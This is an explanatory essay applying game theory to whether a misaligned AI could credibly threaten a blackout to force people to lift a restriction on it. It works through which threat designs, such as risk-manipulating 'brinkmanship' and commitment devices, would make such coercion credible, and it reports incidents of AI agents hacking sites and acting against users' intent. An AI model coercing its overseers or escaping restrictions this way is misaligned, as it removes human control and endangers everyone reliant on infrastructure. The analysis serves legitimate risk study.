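# The credibility of threats an AI could not carry out without harming itself

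## What makes a threat believable, and what an AI runs on

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such a system might try extortion, threatening to wreck something people cannot do without, such as the electricity supply, unless they meet its demands. But AI systems also need electricity, data centres, communication networks and the people who keep all of these working, so an AI that carried out the threat would damage itself along with everyone else. Since the 1950s, game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, have examined whether people should believe threats that would also harm whoever carried them out, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind.

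### Threats, demands and credibility

A threat is an announcement that the threatener will harm you unless you meet a demand. Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening harm that the threatener can still withhold, since harm that has already happened gives nobody a reason to comply. The economist Schelling (1960) built his theory on this point in *The Strategy of Conflict*. He used "strategy" to mean exploiting force held in reserve, and remarked that a successful strike may be one that never takes place.

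A threat is credible if the other side has reason to believe the threatener would carry it out if they refused the demand. Credibility is different from ability. A man with a grenade in a crowded lift can obviously pull the pin, but the other passengers may doubt that he would. Credibility is also different from size. Schelling thought a threat was too large only when its size made people disbelieve it, as it would if a city announced long prison terms for overtime parking.

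When a shop announces that it will match any price cut by the shop across the road, the rival has little reason to doubt it, because the shop would lose its customers if it didn't. Schelling describes making such a threat as simply communicating one's own incentives.

A driver in a narrow street shouts that he will ram the oncoming car unless it backs up. If the other driver backs up, he loses nothing by having threatened her. If she stays put, ramming her would dent his own car, bring in the police and the insurers, and leave the street as blocked as before. He didn't want to crash before he shouted, and her refusal doesn't change that. She can work this out, so she stays where she is. What he would lose by carrying out the threat is the cost to the threatener, and it is the reason she doubts him.

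A threat can still work when carrying it out would harm the person making it. Schelling points out that the harm to the other side need not even be the greater of the two. A driver might succeed by threatening to smash an old car with his new one, provided the old car's owner believed him, and so might a union that threatens a long strike over a few cents an hour. On Schelling's account, such threateners need to change their incentives, or show that their incentives are not what they seem, so that the other side expects them to go ahead. They might stake their reputation on it, for instance, or hand the decision to an agent who would not bear the loss.

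### The game of chicken

The usual model of a contest in which each side can ruin both is the game of chicken. Two drivers race toward each other, and each can swerve or keep going. A driver who swerves while the other keeps going loses face. If neither swerves, they crash. With invented numbers, where higher is better, the outcomes look like this:

| | B swerves | B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | A 0, B 0 | A −1, B 1 |
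| **A keeps going** | A 1, B −1 | A −10, B −10 |

Each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other, keeping going if the other will swerve (1 rather than 0) and swerving if the other will keep going (−1 rather than −10). So there are two outcomes in which neither driver would want to change his own move, one where A gives way and one where B does. The payoffs alone do not determine which one occurs.

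Whether A does better to swerve depends on how likely he thinks B is to keep going. If that chance is *q*, A's average result from swerving is −*q*. If he keeps going, he gets 1 with chance 1 − *q* and −10 with chance *q*, which averages 1 − 11*q*. The two are equal when *q* is one tenth, and above that A does better to swerve. So at these payoffs B only has to convince A that the chance is above one in ten, and a worse crash would lower that threshold.

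A blackout threat resembles the game of chicken in that both sides do worst when nobody gives way. The two drivers choose at the same moment, but the AI would decide what to do after learning how people had answered its demand. That puts the AI in the position of the man in the narrow street.

### What a large AI system needs in order to run

How costly a blackout would be for an AI depends on what it needs. A trained model is, physically, a very large file of numbers, and a copy can sit on an unpowered disk for years. To do anything at all it has to run on machines, and the machines need a good deal else:

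- Chips: large numbers of specialised processors, which fail or wear out and which somebody then has to replace.
- Electricity, without interruption and in large amounts. It normally comes from a public grid whose power plants people operate.
- Cooling. Nearly all the power a chip draws turns into heat, and a chip that gets too hot slows down and then shuts off. The cooling equipment itself needs power and often water.
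- Networks, both inside the data centre, where they let thousands of chips work as one machine, and outside it. An AI without an outside connection could go on computing but could not reach anybody.
- Repair staff, at the data centre and also at the power plants, substations and telephone exchanges it relies on.
- Suppliers of spare parts, fuel and new chips, and the firms that supply them in turn.

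The research group AI Impacts has argued that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself, because it would still need advanced chips. Making them takes one of the most complicated supply chains there is. Each step has only a few important firms, the steps are scattered across the world, and much of the knowledge is held by engineers who learned it by apprenticeship, which other organisations have found hard to copy. A blackout would do less harm, since it would leave the engineers alive, but it would stop the factories they work in. AI Impacts allows that an AI might learn to do all this work itself, but it would first have to test each skill in practice, and people would notice an AI running its own chip factory far more easily than one lying about its goals.

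An AI's dependence is how much of its ability to run and pursue its goals it would lose without human labour and human-run infrastructure. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models the opposite, independence, as a number from 0 to 1.

An AI depends less on the public grid than the list suggests. Data centres have their own backup power, and Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, report two recent events in which it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. They examine whether the US government could stop an escaped AI by cutting its electricity, which backup power would make harder. Backup power would also let an AI keep running through the start of a blackout it had caused.

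### The worked example

Suppose an AI is under a restriction, such as a rule that keeps it off certain computer systems. It demands that people lift the restriction and threatens to cause a general blackout if they refuse. If they do refuse, the AI either backs down or carries out the threat.

| What happens | The AI gets | People get |
|---|---|---|
| People comply | 10 | −4 |
| People refuse and nothing follows | 6 | 0 |
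| People refuse and the AI carries out the threat | 0 | −20 |

These payoffs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. They can be compared within a column but not added across the two columns, which use different scales. The AI's figures represent how well each outcome serves its goals and don't imply that it feels anything. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of how AI agents influence one another, treats costs to an AI in much the same way: an agent may not experience harm, but others can put its tasks, the tools it relies on and its performance scores at risk.

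If people were sure that the AI would carry out its threat, they would do better to comply, losing 4 instead of 20. If they were sure it would not, they would do better to refuse and lose nothing. Their choice therefore depends on what they expect the AI to do after a refusal, when it can keep 6 by doing nothing or drop to 0 by causing the blackout. Causing it would lose the AI 6 points, more than the 4 it would gain (from 6 to 10) if the restriction were removed. The next section applies subgame perfection, game theorists' formal test of whether a threatener would still choose to carry out a threat like this when the time came.

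The example assumes that the AI is able to cause a general blackout, so the only question is whether it would. It also assumes that no blackout follows once people have given in. Schelling noted that a threat of massive destruction may work only if the other side can expect to be spared when it complies. The grounds for that expectation are called assurance, and in practice they might be weak. The demand is simple because Schelling also held that vague terms undermine a threat, since both sides would rather find an excuse to avoid the punishment when the moment for it comes. Here the restriction is either in force or not. The following sections keep this set-up and change one number at a time.

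### The record up to December 2026

The scenario is hypothetical. As of 4 December 2026, there appears to be no record of an AI threatening infrastructure to get its way. News coverage might miss such a case, since disclosure can be slow. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health-statistics site on 18 June 2026, and according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, the government has criticised the company for taking almost three months to tell it.

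METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intent by July 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026). The best known happened that month, when OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In both that case and the Australian one, the agents took what they were after without making a demand, so neither was coercion.

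The nearest thing to a demand from an AI is an extortion case from the same month. Sysdig, a cloud security company, described an operation it called JadePuffer, in which an AI agent encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records on a victim's server and wrote a ransom note with a Bitcoin address for payment. Early reports, such as Constantin (2026), *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, presented the attack as one that no human directed. Within days, Sysdig clarified that a person had set up and steered the operation, supplied its servers and chosen the victim, as reported in Ukrainian in Сизов (2026), *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини*. The agent was therefore a tool in someone else's extortion. The most relevant difference from a blackout threat is that refusing to unlock a victim's files does the extortionist almost no harm.

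Some people suspected AI of bringing down infrastructure in November 2026. Within a few days, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US Federal Aviation Administration all had serious failures, and the aviation agency's grounded flights nationwide for nearly five hours. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, passed on an unnamed expert's theory that advanced AI was overwhelming older systems. He offered no technical evidence, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026), and investigators and companies have pointed to separate technical faults; at the aviation agency, suspicion fell on a contractor's installation of a router. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, also thought the outages were probably unconnected. Mullin said he was 98% certain that there had been no cyberattack, and that nobody had claimed responsibility,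 as quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026). The lack of a claim counts against coercion in particular, because someone who wants a concession has to let the victims know who is hurting them and what would make it stop.

In laboratory tests, Smith and colleagues instructed AI models to coerce another AI agent and gave them tools they could use to do it. In most of the tests, the other agent could approve or reject the models' requests. Most of the models that complied made explicit threats, including some to harm a named person. The tools could disrupt the other agent's work or put a person's money and reputation at risk. Smith and colleagues describe no threats against infrastructure.

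## The case that the threat is empty

Sceptics argue that people can refuse the AI's demand without consequence, because causing a blackout after a refusal would harm the AI and gain it nothing. Game theorists can state this argument exactly, but they need a stricter concept than Nash equilibrium, which does not rule out such threats.

### Two equilibria

In game theory, a strategy is a player's plan for every situation that could arise, including those that never occur. The people in the example have two strategies, to comply or to refuse. The AI makes a choice only if they refuse, so it also has two, to strike or to back down.

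| | AI plans to strike if refused | AI plans to back down if refused |
|---|---|---|
| **People comply** | AI 10, people −4 | AI 10, people −4 |
| **People refuse** | AI 0, people −20 | AI 6, people 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. The bottom right cell is a Nash equilibrium. If people switched to complying, their payoff would fall from 0 to −4, and if the AI switched to striking, its payoff would fall from 6 to 0.

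The top left cell is a Nash equilibrium too. People who switched to refusing would go from −4 to −20. The AI gets 10 whatever it plans, because people comply and it never has to carry out the plan. Kreps and Wilson (1982) make the same observation in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* about a firm that plans a price war against any newcomer: the plan costs the firm nothing as long as no newcomer arrives. So "people comply because the AI would strike" and "people refuse because it wouldn't" are both Nash equilibria.

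### Working back from a refusal

The German economist Reinhard Selten met this difficulty in the early 1960s, in work unrelated to threats of destruction. He was running laboratory experiments on a market with a few sellers and customers who were slow to change their habits, and he wanted a theoretical solution to compare them with. In *Reinhard Selten*, his autobiographical note for the Nobel Foundation, he recalls that the full game was too hard, so he solved a simpler version and found one natural equilibrium, but that the game had many others. He defined subgame perfection in a 1965 paper to describe what set his solution apart. He writes that he did not suspect others would cite the paper almost entirely for that definition.

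A subgame is what remains of a game from some decision point onward, when everybody knows what has happened up to then. In his Nobel lecture, *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames*, Selten (1994) defines an equilibrium as subgame perfect if the players' strategies also form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that nobody will reach if everyone follows the plan.

The worked example has two subgames, the whole game and the part that begins when people refuse. In the second, only the AI has a choice, and it gets a payoff of 6 by backing down or 0 by striking, so a plan to strike is not its best move. The equilibrium in which people comply therefore fails the test of subgame perfection, even though nobody in it ever refuses.

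Backward induction, which starts from the last decision, gives the same answer. The AI makes that decision, and it would back down. People can work this out, so they expect a payoff of 0 from refusing and −4 from complying. They refuse and the AI backs down, which is the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the example.

Changing the numbers does not easily change the result. After a refusal, the AI's choice depends only on its own payoffs of 6 and 0, so it does not matter how badly a blackout would hurt people. How much the AI wants the restriction lifted does not matter either, because by then the demand has failed. An AI that threatened a longer blackout to sound more frightening would probably be less believable, because the longer blackout would harm it more.

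### What the AI would be destroying

The argument also needs a reason to think that a real AI would prefer the 6 to the 0. Sceptics argue that it would because it depends on people. In a version common in online debates about AI, a system that wants to keep running could not wreck human society without ending itself, at least until it had robots to do all the work that people do for it. It would do better to earn money quietly and pay for its own servers.

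*Incentives and Selection*, an essay on an AI risk forum, argues that causing the collapse of civilisation would be "robustly unprofitable" for an AI, because it could buy more than 99% of goods and services more cheaply than it could produce them alone. That could hold even for an AI that did most jobs better than people, since it would still gain by concentrating on what it did best and trading for the rest, a principle economists call comparative advantage. The writer makes an exception for AI systems that value harm to people for its own sake. The 99% figure is a guess, and the essay is about collapse and extinction rather than blackouts, but a general blackout would shut the same markets for as long as it lasted.

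The usual reply is that the AI would only have to expect that it could rebuild after the blackout, even if it was not self-sufficient when the blackout began. Stocks of fuel and spare parts would last longer if most other electricity users had lost power. One commenter on the essay imagines an early AI that keeps a few small data centres while everything else collapses, then rebuilds over years or decades, hiring people for the physical work. On this view, nearly all the value an AI could hope for lies in the future, and a collapse might protect its share by distracting the developers who could alter the AI or build a rival.

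In the worked example, the reply puts a different number in place of the 0. Call it *X*, the value of a blackout to the AI once it has allowed for its chance of recovering. There are then three possibilities:

- If *X* is below 6, the AI still prefers to back down, and the threat is empty.
- If *X* is between 6 and 10, the AI would strike after a refusal but would rather have its demand met. The threat is credible, and people can avoid the blackout by complying.
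- If *X* is above 10, the AI prefers the blackout even to getting what it asked for. Complying then buys people nothing.

Suppose the AI values a rebuilt world without human control at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. *X* would pass 6 when the AI put its chance of rebuilding at 6%, and 10 when it put the chance at 10%. The AI has a use for a threat only when its estimate is between those two figures. The more it cares about the distant future, the narrower that range becomes. So the reply gives a reason to fear an AI that would cause a collapse without demanding anything, but a much weaker reason to expect extortion.

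The essay's writer answered the commenter that the rebuilding story assumes too much, including that the AI no longer needs civilisation's infrastructure and is better than people at almost everything. Another commenter thought such an AI would have easier ways to protect itself, such as winning people over or restricting their access to computers. Neither side offered measurements. A later section looks at the evidence on how much a blackout would harm an AI.

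### The chain-store paradox

The argument so far assumes that the AI makes only one demand. If it expected to make more, it might carry out its threat after the first refusal so that later threats would be believed. Selten studied this possibility too, using the example of a chain store that faces a series of competitors.

A chain store has branches in, say, twenty towns, and in each town one trader is considering opening a rival shop. The traders decide in turn, each seeing what happened to those before. If a trader opens, the store can share the market peacefully or start a price war in which both lose money. In a single town, the threat of a price war is empty for the same reason as the blackout threat: once the rival has opened, sharing pays better. With twenty towns, the store seems to have a good reason to fight the first few rivals, to scare off the others.

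Backward induction removes that reason. In the twentieth town the store has no later traders to deter, so it shares the market, and the trader, who can foresee this, opens. A price war in the nineteenth town would change nothing in the twentieth, so the store shares the market there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so every trader opens and the store never fights.

Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, called this a "disturbing disagreement" between theory and how people would plausibly play. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out the theory's strange implication that a trader who had watched the store start a price war against every earlier rival would still be completely confident that it would not start another. In the blackout case, this implies that people who had refused an AI nineteen times and suffered nineteen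 blackouts would refuse the twentieth demand without worry.

Selten did not think that people reason like this, and he believed that explaining their behaviour would take a theory of limited rationality. In his Nobel lecture he cited his own experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating the other, although both would be better off if neither did. When players know how many rounds there will be, backward induction predicts that they will cheat from the first round. Experienced players instead cooperated until shortly before the end. But in some experiments on markets with few sellers, the sellers did not cooperate. Selten concluded that only experiments can show when play settles into a subgame perfect equilibrium.

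### How a small doubt changes the answer

Milgrom and Roberts trace the paradox to one assumption, that the store's preference for sharing over fighting is common knowledge. This means that everyone knows the preference, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. If the assumption fails even slightly, the reasoning from the last town back to the first no longer holds.

Kreps and Wilson instead suppose that the traders see a small chance that the store profits from price wars or enjoys them. An ordinary store, which does neither, can then imitate such a store by fighting. If it ever shares a market, the traders know it is ordinary, and every later trader opens. The store would therefore rather lose money on one price war than face competitors in all the remaining towns. So while many towns remain, even an ordinary store would fight, and the traders stay out because they expect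 this.

In one example, a trader would gain as much from being accepted peacefully as it would lose in a price war. If the traders think there is a one in ten chance that the store likes price wars, none of them opens until three towns are left. If they put the chance at one in a thousand, they still stay out as long as there are more than ten towns to go. Traders can be deterred even when all of them know that the store is ordinary, provided they are unsure whether the others know it.

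Milgrom and Roberts get a similar result from a different doubt. Their traders allow for a small chance that the store follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting. This version fits an AI rather well, since people might suspect that training had left it with a habit of carrying out its threats. As that chance shrinks towards zero, the threat still has some deterrent effect, while the probability of an actual price war falls to zero. A long period without blackouts would therefore not prove that an AI's threats were empty, because people might have been giving in.

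Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any result from such models by choosing the initial doubt cleverly enough, and game theory gives no rule for choosing it. They also conceded that in their model a single retreat permanently ruins a reputation, which makes the reputation more valuable than it might otherwise be. The models show that a threat that is empty in one encounter need not be empty in a long series of encounters, but not that an AI would have such a series.

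### How many encounters an AI would get

In the worked example, a strike lowers the AI's payoff by 6. Each later demand that people meet, when they would otherwise have refused, raises its payoff by 4 (from 6 to 10), so the AI needs two such successes to make up for the strike. If it could not tell how many more demands it would get to make, it would have to expect more than 1.5 on average for the strike to be worthwhile. This means that the chance of another encounter after each one would have to be above 60%. Kreps and Wilson's condition for a store that values later profits less than present ones gives the same cut-off at these payoffs. These calculations assume that a single strike would convince people for good.

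A chain store survives a price war and can benefit from the reputation it gains by fighting one. An AI that had blacked out a country might have little working hardware left, and the people who restored the power would be looking for its copies and closing off whatever access it had used. Its dependence on the infrastructure it attacked would make the strike harmful to itself and a second encounter less likely. Developers also replace their models often, and a newer model might have different goals, in which case the old one would have harmed itself for a reputation that did it no good.

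An AI might do better in some circumstances. Many copies of a model can run at once, and if people took the behaviour of one copy as a guide to the rest, all of them could benefit from the same record. The series need not involve many different opponents either, since Kreps and Wilson found that a store behaves the same way whether it faces one rival repeatedly or several different ones in turn. An AI might also carry out small threats that harm it little. But people would learn only a little from these about its readiness to lose 6, because an AI that would never carry out a threat that harms it a lot could still easily carry out small ones.

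People would have reputations to protect too. A government that expected demands from many AI systems would have reason to refuse the first, even if refusing did some harm, to discourage the rest. Kreps and Wilson's second model covers a similar contest, in which the store is also unsure about its rival and the two meet repeatedly. Each side then has a motive to hold out, as in the game of chicken. Reputation can therefore make sense of threats to do small, repeatable harm, but it does little to answer the sceptic about a general blackout, which an AI might manage only once.

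### What the sceptic has to assume

The sceptic's conclusion for a single encounter follows from the set-up of the worked example, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject part of the set-up. Each of the next five sections examines a view that denies one of the five features of the set-up that matter.

- **The AI fully controls whether the blackout happens.** If it could take a step that brought only a one-in-ten risk of a blackout, that step would cost it 0.6 on average instead of 6.
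- **The AI cannot bind itself in advance.** If it had already handed the decision to some automatic mechanism, its preference for 6 over 0 after a refusal would no longer matter.
- **The damage is all or nothing.** An AI that could cause an hour's power cut in one district, and repeat it, might lose less each time than it stood to gain.
- **The AI has something to lose.** It backs down to keep its 6. If people were about to shut it down whatever it did, there would be no 6 to keep.
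- **People know what the AI prefers.** They refuse because they are sure it would back down. At the example's payoffs they would do better to comply as soon as they put the chance of a strike above one in five.

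## Threatening a risk instead of a certainty

The sceptic puts the chance of a blackout after a refusal at zero, because the AI would choose not to cause one. People would do better to comply only if the chance were at least one in five. Schelling described a kind of threat that avoids this objection, because the threatener only partly controls the outcome. He set it out in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, and developed it in *Arms and Influence* (1966).

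### Two climbers on a slope

Someone who says only that he *may* carry out a threat usually weakens it. He has admitted that the decision is still his, and the other side, knowing he would prefer not to hurt himself, will doubt that he would go through with it. Schelling thought that "may" could work only if the threatener himself was unsure what would happen, because of something he could not fully control, such as an accident, a third party, a false alarm or a muddle in his own government.

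Schelling illustrated this kind of threat with two climbers roped together on a slope that gets steeper towards a drop. Neither can tell quite how slippery it is, so one who walks a little way down might fall despite his best efforts and drag the other after him. The political scientists Pauly and McDermott, retelling the story, have him stand on one foot or dance on loose gravel. He has to accept a greater risk of slipping than the other climber will, but he never has to be willing to jump. If the ground were flat right up to a sharp edge, he could threaten to jump, but the other would have no reason to believe him.

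Brinkmanship means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster so that the other side gives way first. The risk has to be real. A man in a rowing boat who says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both" will not convince his companion, but he might if he starts rocking it. Schelling wrote that a government cannot simply announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do something that makes everyone less sure they can keep matters under control.

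Threatening a risk has an advantage over threatening a certainty when the other side refuses. An AI that had threatened a certain blackout would have to cause one or show that it had been bluffing. An AI that had threatened a one-in-twenty risk of a blackout could carry out its threat by running that risk, and nineteen times out of twenty there would be no blackout. The lack of a blackout would therefore not show that the threat was empty. But people who had not seen the AI run the risk might not be able to tell whether it had done so or had been bluffing.

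### How much risk each side would run

A side's critical risk is the highest chance of disaster it will accept rather than give way. For people in the worked example, it is 0.2. Above that, refusing is worse for them on average than complying.

The AI gets 6 if it backs down. If it knew that people would give in as long as it held firm through a risk *r* of a blackout, holding firm would give it 10 without a blackout and 0 with one, an average of 10 − 10*r*. That is better than 6 only while *r* is below 0.4. In general, a side's critical risk is the difference between its payoffs from winning and giving way, divided by the difference between its payoffs from winning and disaster. This is 4/20 = 0.2 for people and 4/10 = 0.4 for the AI. So at any risk between 0.2 and 0.4, people would rather comply than hold out, while the AI would still stand firm if it expected to win.

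In practice the AI could not be sure of winning, because it might, for example, have misjudged how much people dislike the demand. The table shows how confident it would need to be for a threat to be worth making, if a refusal caused a blackout with probability *r* and otherwise changed nothing.

| Risk of blackout after a refusal | People's average if they refuse | AI's average if they refuse | Chance of compliance the AI needs |
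|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2 | 5.4 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | −5 | 4.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | −8 | 3.6 | 0.38 |
| 1 (a certain blackout) | −20 | 0 | 0.60 |

If the AI threatens a 0.25 risk of a blackout, it gets 10 if people comply and 4.5 on average if they refuse. Without a threat it gets 6, so the threat is worth making if the AI thinks the chance of compliance is above about 0.27. Threatening a certain blackout would require a chance above 0.6. The smaller threat is therefore the better gamble, provided the risk is large enough to make people comply. At a risk of 0.1, people would refuse, because they would lose 2 on average by refusing and 4 by complying.

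These results depend on the invented payoffs, especially the AI's payoff from a blackout. If a blackout left the AI at −10 instead of 0, because it depended more on what the blackout destroyed, its critical risk would fall to 0.2, the same as people's, and it would lose its advantage. People would also accept more risk to resist a larger demand. If complying meant a loss of 8 instead of 4, they would hold out up to a risk of 0.4.

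Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, used the idea to explain how a threat can work although carrying it out would be irrational. He wrote that the blackmailer's problem is to make the threat sufficiently plausible to the victim. It is plausible enough when the victim's estimate of the chance that it will be carried out reaches the victim's critical risk. If the critical risk is 0.2, the threat can succeed even though the victim thinks the blackmailer will probably back down. Ellsberg listed four ways to raise the victim's estimate: the blackmailer can bind himself irrevocably, put up something he would forfeit by backing down, make the victim unsure what a rational person would do, or be or seem irrational. Slantchev (2014), in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, treats manipulating risk as a separate source of credibility, alongside reducing one's freedom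 of action and changing one's future payoffs.

Ellsberg also warned that the payoffs and risks in such calculations are subjective estimates, which made successful blackmail an art rather than a matter of logic. An AI and the people it was threatening would each have to guess the other's true value, given here as 0.4 for the AI and 0.2 for the people.

### Why the risk has to start before the answer

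Making the risk smaller does not by itself make the threat credible. If people refuse and the AI is still free to choose, a step that carries a 0.25 risk of blackout lowers its average payoff from 6 to 4.5. This loss is smaller than the loss from a certain blackout, but the AI would still not take the step, and people could predict this.

Schelling distinguished threats meant to stop someone from acting from threats meant to make someone act. A driver who has parked across a road can stay there and leave the decision to collide to whoever is coming. Making a parked driver move is harder, since the person threatening him has to arrange to collide unless he gives way. Threats of this second type therefore often take the form of punishment that continues until the other side acts. Nobody would start a certain disaster that he would share in, but Schelling argued that he might start a moderate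 risk of one and keep it going until the other side gave way. An AI that wanted a restriction lifted would need this second type of threat, since it would be trying to make people act.

Schelling's ideal device was a little black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and if the wrong number comes up, the box starts a war. The owner demonstrates the box to the enemy, then turns it on and cannot stop it until the enemy has met his demands.

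Suppose a box of this kind carried a 1% risk of a general blackout each day. If only compliance could end the risk, the chance of escaping a blackout would fall to about 74% after a month and under 3% after a year, so people would do best to comply at once. The AI would then have run a risk of only a percent or two. Schelling pointed out that too large a risk would defeat its purpose, since the disaster might come before the other side had time to comply.

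If the AI could switch the box off, holding out would be worthwhile for people who expected it to stop within 22 days, because the total risk over that time stays just under 0.2. The AI would have a reason to keep going if it expected them to give in within 50 days, when the total risk nears 0.4. Both sides could hold these expectations at once, and the box would then keep spinning. Schelling accepted that a risk the threatener could call off did not guarantee a win. It turned a contest the threatener would lose by default into one over who would tolerate the risk longer.

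### The Cuban missile crisis

Scholars most often illustrate brinkmanship with the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered the navy to stop ships carrying weapons to the island, an operation he called a quarantine. The quarantine could not remove the missiles already there. On the brinkmanship reading, which Pauly and McDermott summarise, it put pressure on the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev by making it more likely that somebody would open fire. Neither leader could plausibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, but both could see how one might start unintentionally.

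Several of the most dangerous events happened without orders from either leader. Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without permission from Moscow. At nearly the same time, the confused pilot of another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. The American fighters that took off in response carried nuclear-tipped missiles, because standard alert procedures called for them. American radars hurriedly set up to face south were prone to error, and there were several false warnings of missile attack.

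Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In the language of critical risk, he reached his limit before Kennedy did. But Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, so fear of the risk was not Khrushchev's only reason to settle. None of the accidents led to war. After each one, somebody could still decide what to do next, and Kennedy did not order an attack in return for the lost plane. The crisis is therefore good evidence that leaders can lose control of events during a confrontation, but weaker evidence that this loss of control can lead to the disaster itself.

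### Is anything left to chance?

The political scientist Robert Powell made this into an objection in 1985. As Pauly and McDermott explain it, he separated two models of nuclear strategy. In the first, each side pressures the other with the risk that escalation will run out of control. In the second, leaders keep control and pressure each other by inflicting limited damage. Powell argued that if rational leaders choose every step deliberately, a limited step stays limited. No leader would take the last step to all-out war, because it would be irrational, so "there is nothing to be left to chance".

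The sceptic's backward induction applies here too. Suppose the AI could cause a general blackout only by taking ten steps, each more dangerous than the one before, and could stop after any of them. At the tenth it would face the same choice between 6 and 0 as before, and it would stop. If people knew this, nine steps would frighten them no more than one, apart from the harm each step itself did. This assumes that the blackout could not start before the tenth step and that the AI would not take that step by accident.

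Later models mostly assume some chance that a conflict will get out of control and ask how the two sides would use that risk. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015), using more military force also creates more risk, and a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side. By this logic, an AI that expected people to hold out would take milder action. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) models states fighting a conventional conflict that could escalate by accident into a nuclear exchange. These models can show what would follow if a conflict could get out of control, but they cannot show that it could.

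The historical evidence that states can slide into war unintentionally may be thinner than Schelling's readers tend to assume. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, a roundtable on Pauly and McDermott's article of the same name, Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023) recall the historian Marc Trachtenberg's argument, made in the early 1990s, that the idea of inadvertent war rested to an extraordinary degree on a single case, the outbreak of the First World War. In the usual account, mobilisation plans carried statesmen into a war they no longer controlled. Trachtenberg found little basis for this in the record. He thought the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, had stopped trying to prevent the war and chosen to let events take their course, which was "an abdication of control" and not a loss of it. Other scholars dispute his reading.

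Trachtenberg's distinction matters because an AI that merely stopped trying to prevent a blackout would still be choosing the blackout. People could then ask, as the sceptic does, why the AI would choose to lose 6.

Some researchers doubt that brinkmanship has much effect, even between nuclear powers. *Standoffs*, a book chapter on crisis bargaining, is part of a wider argument that nuclear weapons are of limited use for coercion. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser have written of a "brinkmanship myth", and studies on that side of the debate have found that such threats are rare because leaders try to keep control in a crisis. In the roundtable, Joshua Rovner suggests that the threats may be inconsequential, neither giving leverage nor causing escalation. Pauly and McDermott answered that the net effect was still unclear.

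### Chance without giving up the choice

Pauly and McDermott agree with Powell that starting a nuclear war would be irrational, but they think something is still left to chance. In their view, the theory wrongly assumed that a risk can frighten people only if leaders lose the power to choose. A leader who can still choose can be unpredictable, because people under stress do not reliably choose what is best for them. Pauly and McDermott identify three sources of chance.

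**Accidents** are the familiar source of risk. Planes collide and warning shots go astray, and leaders can make this more likely by putting forces on alert or sending them closer to the enemy. But an accident leads to nuclear war only if somebody decides to respond. So Pauly and McDermott redraw Schelling's slope as a cliff with ledges. A climber who slips will probably land on a ledge some way down, perhaps injured, and must then decide whether to climb back or go further.

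How a crisis ends depends partly on leaders' self-control. A leader might escalate out of panic, anger or a wish for revenge, or because a false alarm made escalation seem sensible. Leaders cannot be sure in advance how they will react, and their opponents can be even less sure.

The last source is the **control of others**. A commander might have the authority to use a weapon, or use it without authority. In September 1944 the head of British Bomber Command, Arthur Harris, refused clear instructions to concentrate on oil and transport targets and kept bombing German cities. Pauly and McDermott also include limited war here, because a state that starts one may cross a line it did not know about and leave the next decision to its enemy.

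Pauly and McDermott limit their claim to crises between nuclear powers, and much of it depends on human emotion. Nobody knows whether an AI has anything like anger, so it would be unsafe to base a strategy on it. Their three sources of chance are still a useful guide to where an AI might find real chance.

### What could supply real chance for an AI

Power grids involve a kind of chance that nuclear crises lack, because a power failure can spread without anyone deciding that it should. When a line or a power station fails, the electricity it carried moves to others, which may overload and disconnect automatically, and the failure can spread in minutes. In August 2003, faults in Ohio, including power lines touching trees, grew into a blackout that affected some 50 million people in the United States and Canada. An accident in a nuclear crisis still leaves room for a choice, because someone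 has to launch the weapons, but a spreading power failure might not.

This makes Powell's objection weaker for blackouts than for nuclear war. If the AI caused a disturbance and could not predict how far it would spread, it would have no later chance to choose 6 over 0. Most grid failures stay small, so here too there are outcomes short of disaster, but neither the AI nor the operators would fully control which one occurred.

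The two sides would also have to estimate the risk separately, because the odds aren't known as they are with a roulette wheel. Suppose the true risk was 0.3, but the operators believed they could contain the trouble and put it at 0.05. They would refuse, and the AI would have run a serious risk of losing everything for nothing. Pauly and McDermott note that people at the top of organisations tend to overestimate their control over events, which here would lead to more refusals and more blackouts.

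Operators' reactions are another source of risk. After a threat they might disconnect part of the grid to protect it, or a government might cut power to data centres to try to stop the AI, and either step could make matters worse. The AI would not control those decisions, but people would, at least in part. Unlike Schelling's climbers, who cannot make their slope less steep, people could therefore reduce the risk. If careful preparation lowered it from 0.25 to 0.15, refusing would again be their better choice.

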